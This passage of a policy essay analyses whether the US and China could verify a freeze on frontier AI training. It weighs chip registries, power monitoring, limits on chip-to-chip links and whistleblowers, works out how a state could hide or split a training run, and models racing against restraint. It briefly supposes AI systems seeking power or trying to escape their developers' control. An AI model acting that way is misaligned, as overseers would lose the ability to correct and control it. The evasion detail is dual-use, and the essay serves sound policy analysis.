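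One of these methods is to limit or record the traffic between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions in text send out very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still run existing models but couldn't efficiently train a large new one together. Inspectors would check the wiring without seeing the code. But the limits might be too tight for services that handle video, and too loose if researchers learn to train with less communication.

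*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world as evidence for later checks. Baker and colleagues would also sample the data passing between chips. This could show whether the work matched what the owner had declared. But the most thorough version would require redesigned equipment, and both sides would have to be sure that the recorders weren't being used to spy.

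A power meter outside the building reveals much less. During training, all the chips calculate at once and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre to see whether they could detect this rhythm. When the operator did not disguise it, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and only one worked well. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute readings, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise needed roughly two to four times as much computing power.

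The results are encouraging, especially the cost of hiding, but they come from simulations, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms. The daily check has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, so monitoring 500 sites would produce a false alarm about every two days. Inspectors would need a way to resolve each one without accusing the other government of cheating.

Chips could also keep their own records. The H100 already counts its operations, but its makers designed the counters to find faults, and a hostile owner might tamper with them. A more secure chip would run only approved basic software, which would log every job and sign the log with a secret key. This would give a more detailed view than any other method, but each government would have to trust that nobody had planted a flaw in the chip. Baker and colleagues list several cases in which individual researchers on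 small budgets broke similar protections, and fixing a flaw might mean replacing millions of chips.

A quicker option is to seal each existing chip in a tamper-proof case with a small, separate computer. Some designs would also let an outside authority switch the chips off, which Ansari expects many states to find unacceptable.

A verifier can test whether an owner is telling the truth by re-running samples of the declared work. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, together with the data it used in between. The verifier picks a few intervals at random, repeats the work and checks that it ends with nearly the same weights. This would take place at a site that both sides trust. The verifier would supply and guard the machines, and the developer's government would control the doors and data links, so that little information beyond the verdict could leave the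 site. Re-running can't show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors would also have to compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done in that time.

To check a limit on abilities, such as the one OpenAI has proposed, inspectors would also have to test the model and confirm that it was the one the company used. Security features in existing chips could allow such tests without exposing the weights, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic. But testing one model would not reveal a better one that the company hadn't declared.

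### People who know

Hundreds of people usually work on an advanced model. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. Governments could agree to let employees report violations confidentially, meet inspectors regularly and answer a narrow set of questions. Governments would also use spies, with or without an agreement. These methods need no new technology. They also make other checks harder to defeat, because tampering with chips or hiding a building takes accomplices, who could also reveal it.

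Their reliability is much less certain. The Soviet germ-weapons programme, despite its size, stayed hidden for well over a decade. A government could restrict a secret AI project to a small, closely watched team, and that team could shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

The table compares the methods, using time estimates from Scher and Thiergart, Avellar and Grunewald, and Ansari. All the estimates assume that governments want the system to work.

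| Method | What a rival might learn | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns the chips and where they are | Within a year |
| Location checks by signal delay | A chip's rough location | In one to four years |
| Satellites | Nothing it can't already see | Now |
| Inspectors and cameras | Layout, equipment and perhaps secrets | Within a year |
| Slow links between groups of chips | How the site is wired | Soon, with minor changes to existing equipment |
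| Outside power meters | When the site is training | After tests at real data centres |
| Sealed computers beside chips | Code and data, if the device is insecure | In two to three years |
| Records kept by new chips | Code and data, if the chip is insecure | In about five to eight years |
| Re-running declared work | Code, data and weights, if the trusted site leaks | After more research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever employees disclose | Now |

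An agreement signed soon would therefore have to depend mainly on inspectors, employees and spies. Most of the methods that would best protect secrets need more time.

### How large a secret training run would be

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations. One H100 chip running at 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum, would take about 23,000 days to reach that limit. A thousand chips would take 23 days and draw about 1 MW.

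Other proposals put the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The time needed to reach each limit depends on the size of the site:

| Operations | 100 chips (0.1 MW) | 1,000 chips (1 MW) | 10,000 chips (10 MW) | 100,000 chips (100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 231 days | 23 days | 2.3 days | 6 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 6 years | 231 days | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 63 years | 6 years | 231 days | 23 days |
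| 10²⁷ | 630 years | 63 years | 6 years | 231 days |

If satellites can reliably recognise only sites of 10 MW or more, a country could use a thousand H100s to break the strictest ban in just over three weeks, at a site they would probably miss. The chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which is very little for a great power. To break a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, the country would need about 63,000 chips, which would draw about 63 MW. A looser limit is therefore much easier to check, but it also allows much more powerful AI.

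A limit would be even harder to check if developers spread their chips across several sites. Ten sites of 1,000 chips each could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in 23 days, or in 46 if the slow links between them halved their speed. Each site would draw only 1 MW. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents, using ordinary internet connections. The leading models are far larger, so it isn't clear how well this would work for them.

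Small errors at known sites would also matter. A site with 10,000 chips can deliver 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors failed to account for 4 per cent of those hours, the missing time would be enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations, half of the strictest limit. A country with several such sites could exceed the limit using only the hours that inspectors had missed.

Small training runs matter less if the aim is to stop a country from openly abandoning the agreement. A country that had kept 100,000 chips for permitted work could expel the inspectors and finish a run of 10²⁴ operations within hours. But it would gain little from a single run of that size, because many existing models took more than that to train. It would need many larger runs to get far ahead, and those would give its rival time to restart its own chips.

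### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

Governments have managed to limit some technologies with civilian uses but not others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain this by two properties of the technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Monitors have to look more closely when it is low. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes close monitoring more dangerous, because inspectors may see secrets unrelated to the agreement. In their theory, Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security comes from the technology itself.

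| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements that avoid intrusive inspection |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies and found almost no arms control in what they call the "dead zone", where a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones. Drones and cyber weapons are in this zone, but they are also fairly new and very useful to the countries that have them, so the two properties may not fully explain the lack of arms control. Vaynman and Volpe say that technology is only one of several influences.

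AI software as a whole seems to belong in the dead zone, because the same model can help a hospital or an army, and businesses of every kind now use AI. Training the most advanced models is a more hopeful case. Satellite images can't show whether a training job is permitted, but so far this training has needed large sites that only a few companies can afford. That makes it more like nuclear technology, for which governments have accepted close inspection. The comparison is weaker where the same data centres also hold customers' private data or do military work, and it will weaken further if advanced training no longer needs large sites.

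### Better algorithms and missing chips

Better algorithms are probably the most serious threat to any limit based on chips. If the operations needed for a given ability keep falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. A satellite can probably recognise a site with 10,000 chips, but a site with 120 would nearly fit in a shipping container. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

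To enforce the treaty's ban on such research, inspectors would let monitored training runs use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such rules, including some for finding secret projects. But a researcher can develop an idea with a small experiment that looks like many permitted ones, so checking the ban would depend heavily on whistleblowers and spies, and would be much harder than checking the limit on large training runs.

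Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can hold forever. They would monitor the most advanced models so that governments have time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. This approach is more realistic, but it works only if good defences exist. Scher and colleagues doubt that such defences exist for some dangers, such as biological weapons.

Some chips may already be missing. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest but might leave about a million unaccounted for. If each of those performed as well as an H100, together they could do 10²⁷ operations in 23 days. One government is very unlikely to hold them all secretly, and at a single site they would draw about 1,000 MW. A few thousand of them, spread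 over several buildings, would be much harder to find.

One reply is that new chips will soon far outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. They are right if even one secret project could produce a disastrous model. In a contest between two rivals, the share also matters, because a government with millions of monitored chips could quickly overtake a rival using a few thousand hidden ones. If governments tracked every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow.

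### Copied models and military uses

A country can destroy a missile while inspectors watch, but it can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Anyone who keeps a copy can train it further, which takes much less computing power than training a new model. The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on this further training, but sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep without monitoring, would reach it in less than five months. The limit on improving old models is therefore considerably harder to enforce than the limit on training new ones.

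Scher and colleagues conclude that an agreement has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the weights of advanced models inside a few heavily guarded data centres and monitoring everything done with them. Both suggestions make sense for future models, but neither offers a way to recall a model whose developer has already published its weights.

Rules on military use are the hardest to check. Baker and colleagues note that small models may be enough for many narrow military tasks, so an army could train a targeting program without coming near a limit on large training runs. A drone looks the same whether a person or a program chooses its targets, and a software update could switch between the two. To tell which is choosing, inspectors would have to read the drone's software and the records of its operations, which might show them how to defeat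 it.

A limit on large training runs would help a little, because it would also cover the general models that armed forces adapt for their own use. However, no proposed method would give Washington or Beijing much confidence that the other was honoring the promise to keep people involved in major military operations. Each would have to rely on the other's own reasons for keeping a person in charge, such as the fear that a program might start a war by mistake.

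## Whether both sides would prefer a limit on AI to a race

A limit on AI could not last, even with perfect monitoring, if one government expected to do better by racing. In late 2026 the United States is ahead of China in AI, but people disagree about how far ahead and whether such a lead could ever be decisive.

### How far behind Chinese AI is

Estimates made this year of how far China trails the US in AI range from almost nothing to about nine months. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. In October, the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 per cent. But in the spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and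 Innovation (CAISI) judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, shows Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

The website Arena shows users two anonymous answers, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings. In late November the top American model had 1527 points and the best Chinese one 1488, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The 2.6 per cent difference means little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink the difference to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes. The standard formula for such ratings implies that users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. So the gap is small for the questions people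 ask on Arena, many of which both models can probably answer well.

The gap between Chinese and American models is bigger on harder tests. In October the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index so that 60 per cent of it uses private questions or hidden answers. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one. It came first on one coding test but scored 37 per cent on a set of very hard academic questions, against 68 per cent for the best American model. By the end of November, after new American releases, the overall gap was 18 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

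Chinese models do less well on private tests than on public ones, perhaps partly because of distillation, or training on a stronger model's output, which could improve performance on familiar tasks more than on new ones. In September, American agencies accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, and Beijing has rejected the charge. Developers anywhere can also tune their models to public tests.

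The gap also varies by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the American leaders in mathematics, but an earlier Kimi model, K3, trailed the best American models in hacking. British and American government testers gave K3 a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On another test, the American models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases and K3 in none.

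Even on a single index, a gap in points doesn't convert neatly into months. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese and can be downloaded by anyone, have been four months and 8 points behind the best closed models. The highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take about seven months. Four months and seven months can both be right if the leading models have recently improved faster than their long-run average.

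These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that American companies often hold back a finished model for months, while Chinese companies release theirs sooner, so the public gap probably understates the real one. Among released models, Chinese ones trail American ones by roughly four to nine months, and by longer on the hardest work.

Chinese companies are stronger at getting people to use their models. Businesses, government services and consumer devices across China run on them, according to DW, and the American coding company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese one because it was cheap. A buyer who needs only an adequate model may not care who has the best. If the Chinese government thinks the contest is mainly about putting AI to use, it may not believe it is losing.

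### The chip gap and the November controls

The gap between the United States and China is far larger in computing power than in models. Between 2022 and June 2026, the United States received about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power and China less than 10 per cent, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. In the first half of 2026 the American share was 78 per cent. China got 18 per cent of the chips by number, so its average chip was only about half as powerful as the world average.

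Chinese factories can't yet close this gap. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes this year to have less than 4 per cent of the combined computing power of the chips Nvidia sells, largely because China is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT will do about one twenty-fifth as many low-precision operations per second as Nvidia's newest chip.

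China makes up part of the shortage by renting machines abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that these machines could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November targets this renting. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a Chinese-owned company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such a company, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

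The threshold is quite strict. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need about a month to do 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Training the best current models takes far more operations than that. But a customer might rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres. The legal basis may also be open to challenge, since the department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

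If the rule works, it will slow the growth of China's computing power but not stop it. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s today and, before the rule, expected it to have 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented. Without the rented ones, China would still have about 6 million. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, has already delayed its next models for lack of chips, and that China's lag could grow to nine months.

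The controls complicate the prospects for a freeze. A wider gap makes racing more attractive to Washington and pushes China towards its own chips, which a registry based on Taiwanese and American suppliers would not cover. China has ordered few of the H200s that Washington allows it to buy, according to The Straits Times, as it tries to build a domestic industry. But if Washington were willing to relax the controls, it could offer to do so in a negotiation.

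So there is no parity in chips, and the American lead in models is short. Whether a seven-month lead could be decisive depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. At the present pace, a rival seven months behind soon has much the same abilities. If AI made research ten times faster, the leader could make nearly six years' worth of progress, at today's pace, in those seven months. Nobody knows whether that will happen, and the two governments may disagree about it.

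### What a shared danger does to the payoffs

An AI race differs from a missile race because many researchers think it could end in disaster even for the winner. An example shows how much depends on the size of this risk. Suppose a freeze is worth 3 to each side, and a race that ends well is worth 6 to the leader and 2 to the follower. With probability q, the race instead ends in a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, worth −20 to both. These values cover the whole future rather than one year.

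The leader expects 6(1 − q) − 20q from the race, or 6 − 26q. The follower expects 2 − 22q. The follower prefers the freeze whatever q is, since even a safe race is worth only 2 to it and the freeze is worth 3. The leader prefers the freeze only if 6 − 26q is below 3, so q must be above 3/26, or about 0.12.

The threshold moves a good deal with the other numbers:

| Value to the leader of winning safely | Value of a catastrophe | Leader prefers the freeze if q is above |
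|---|---|---|
| 4 | −20 | 4% |
| 6 | −20 | 12% |
| 10 | −20 | 23% |
| 6 | −100 | 3% |

An American official who puts q at 2 per cent will want to race in every row, and one who puts it at 25 per cent will want to stop in every row. Between those figures, the answer depends on how much a lead is worth. Two people with the same values and the same distrust of China can still disagree about a freeze because they disagree about two facts, the size of q and the worth of a lead.

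Expert opinion doesn't settle the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate of the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. These answers cover AI development in general, whereas q in the example is the risk from racing. A freeze might carry some danger too, for example from a secret project. If the chance of catastrophe under the freeze were 5 per cent, the freeze would be worth only 1.85, and the leader would prefer it only if q were above 16 per cent.

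Parity may give rivals less reason to limit AI than it gave them to limit missiles, because a freeze on AI would also give up civilian benefits. In the example, a safe race is worth 8 to the two sides together, while the freeze is worth only 6. If each side had an even chance of finishing first, each would expect 4 from a safe race, so two equal rivals who saw no danger in AI would have little reason to stop. They would prefer the freeze only if q was above about 4 per cent.

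### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, asked in 2025 whether the contest over AI is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau, hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a hare. Each hunter prefers the deer and leaves only if he thinks the others will.

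The same contest can be either game, depending on the risk of catastrophe. The table shows one side's payoffs, first with no risk and then with a 15 per cent risk if one or both sides race. A catastrophe again has a payoff of −20.

| | Rival holds back, no risk | Rival races, no risk | Rival holds back, 15% risk | Rival races, 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Race | 5 | 1 | 1.25 | −2.15 |

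Without the risk, a government does better to race whether its rival holds back (5 against 3) or races (1 against 0). With the risk, it still does better to race if its rival races, but once the risk is above 8 per cent it does better to hold back if its rival does. Both sides then prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and each does better to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. With these numbers, that means putting the chance of the rival's restraint above about one in three.

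Monitoring an agreement is easier in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because it has to reassure a government that would rather not cheat instead of deterring one that would gain from cheating. But each side must also know that its rival sees the danger. If Beijing believed q was 15 per cent but thought Washington put it at 2 per cent, it would expect Washington to race and would race itself.

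### What a close race does to safety

The examples so far treat q as fixed, but developers can take more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this choice. Each team has a level of skill and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. The model also includes a measure of enmity, e, and when e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

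If two teams both know who is ahead and by how much, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead in skill divided by e, the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the follower would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. If the teams are tied, safety is zero and disaster is certain. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces that chance to 40 per cent.

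Information makes disaster more likely in this model. Suppose that each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with full enmity. If neither team knows even its own skill, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and disaster follows half the time. If both teams know both skills, the average lead is one-third, so the average chance of disaster rises to two-thirds. Teams that learn they are nearly level cut their safety to almost nothing, and this outweighs the extra care taken by teams that learn they are far ahead.

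The percentages aren't forecasts, since they depend on simple assumptions about the trade-off between safety and speed. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that information about rivals' capabilities can reduce the risk in some kinds of race. For instance, a government that wrongly believes it is in a close race would have reason to slow down if it learned the truth.

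Parity makes a freeze easier to agree on, but it also makes the race more dangerous if the talks fail. If the two sides exchange data on chips and models before there is any limit, they could learn that they are close and speed up. Exchanging the same data would be much less risky under a limit that both sides were keeping.

### Keeping the lead

American officials mostly want to keep racing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, blamed state regulations, blocked data centres and proposals to pre-approve advanced models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote after the release of Kimi K3, as News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026) reports.

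There is a good case for this view. The United States has most of the world's chips, and its share is growing, so it has more to gain from a race than China does. Checks on an agreement would be weak for some years, and if China cheated successfully, the United States would have given up its lead for nothing. The race models also suggest that a leader can be careful only if it has a comfortable margin over its rival, an argument that even people very worried about AI can accept. Amodei defends chip controls on these grounds. A larger lead might also get Washington better terms if it decided to negotiate later.

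But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Under an administration that rejects slowing down, a wider gap may just mean more powerful American models sooner. The lead may also not last until later talks. In July many people thought Kimi K3 had erased the lead, and by September newer models had pushed K3 from third place to ninth. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), calls the gap "narrow and fragile". The United States lost its nuclear monopoly and its advantage in multiple-warhead missiles within a few years, and then had to negotiate about weapons both sides had.

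The fear that China would overtake the United States during a slowdown also depends on how Chinese companies have kept up. If much of their progress comes from distilling American models, as American agencies allege, an American pause would slow them down too, and they would have difficulty moving far ahead alone. Officials who blame distillation for China's success therefore can't easily argue that China would race past a slower America. That argument is stronger if Chinese companies have mostly caught up through their own research.

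### Agreeing now

Those who want an early agreement argue that it won't matter which country wins the race if nobody can control the AI it builds. In the example, this means that q is high and that being ahead doesn't protect the leader. The leader then has a selfish reason to stop, even if it neither trusts China nor wishes it well. A catastrophe would be permanent, while a delay of some years would only postpone the benefits of AI.

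Timing strengthens their case, because better algorithms will make training runs easier to hide and nobody can recall a published model. Chinese developers already publish some of the strongest ones. Governments that wait for a frightening incident before preparing to monitor a limit may be too late.

This argument is weakest for people who think q is small. A country in the lead is unlikely to give up its advantage because of a danger it doesn't believe in, however good the treaty. Better evidence about the danger might therefore help an agreement more than better inspection would. If AI systems repeatedly tried to escape their developers' control, for example, American and Chinese estimates of q might both rise above the threshold. But several years in which very capable models stayed under control would be a good reason to lower those estimates.

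An early agreement also needs to cover what happens after the freeze. If a freeze lasts ten years and nobody has learned how to control superintelligence by then, the two governments will face the same choice again, perhaps with easier ways to cheat. Supporters need either a believable plan for safety research during the freeze or a willingness to keep it going for a very long time.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

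A third proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, needs no agreement because it relies on the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out how a government could respond to a rival's bid for dominance. The government could spy on the project, secretly corrupt the training, openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the building. They think something like this deterrent already exists, since large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend.

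The threat of sabotage is attractive because it doesn't depend on trust, inspectors or the votes of 67 senators. It also gives the leader a reason to accept a freeze, which a promise of fair treatment may not. In the example, suppose that successful sabotage stops the project before it can cause a catastrophe and leaves the leader with a payoff of 2. If q is zero, the leader prefers the freeze when the chance of successful sabotage is above 75 per cent. If q is 5 per cent, a 63 per cent chance is enough.

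Those probabilities are high, and a threat must also be clear enough to prevent a mistake. AI improves in many small steps, so it is hard to tell whether a training run is a bid for dominance or routine product development. A government may act too late if it waits for proof, or start a war over an ordinary product if it acts early. Developers could also limit the damage from an attack by spreading their work across sites or keeping copies of a model elsewhere.

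Sabotage seems more useful for backing up an agreement than for replacing one. If each side knew that its rival could disrupt a secret project, it would expect to gain less from cheating. But both sides would still need to know what they had to stop doing to avoid an attack, and working that out together would be a form of arms control.

### Whether Beijing could accept a freeze from behind

In the worked example, the follower always wants a freeze, but real Chinese policy is less simple. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government called for AI to stay under human control but opposed exclusive groupings and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI. A Chinese standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 lists the possibility that AI will one day seek power and try to take control from humans. The State Council's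 "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030.

Some leading Chinese experts go further. In Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin and the former diplomat Fu Ying joined Western researchers in a statement on red lines for AI, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The statement shows that concern about losing control of AI isn't only Western, but it doesn't show how much influence the Chinese experts have on Xi Jinping.

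These documents suggest that Beijing takes the danger seriously enough to discuss it, but sees AI development as China's right. A freeze at present levels would look to Beijing much as the 1964 missile freeze looked to Moscow. After the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times quoted Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, as saying that the summit would not change Washington's basic choice to compete with China. If Chinese leaders share that view, they will doubt that American offers to slow down are sincere.

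China's answer should also depend on whether it expects to catch up. Suppose a freeze that locked in the American lead was worth 4 to the United States and 2 to China. If China was sure to finish second, it would accept the freeze at any q above zero. If it thought it had a 40 per cent chance of finishing first, it would value a safe race at 3.6 and would accept the freeze only if q was above about 7 per cent. The United States, if it was sure of winning, would accept this freeze at any q above 8 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for an equal freeze. So a freeze that favours the leader may be possible if both governments think the danger is substantial, but Chinese leaders would be hard to persuade if they thought the danger was small and their own prospects good.

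The terms could reduce the inequality. A ceiling on capability set somewhat above today's best American models would let China keep improving until it caught up, probably within a year of the Americans reaching the ceiling. Beijing might find that fair, but Washington would be giving up its lead in models. A cap on the size of each training run would apply equally to both countries, but the United States would still have several times as many chips for running its models. China would then probably ask the United States to lift some of its chip controls, and American officials who regard those controls as their main advantage would have to decide whether a Chinese promise to observe the cap was worth the concession.
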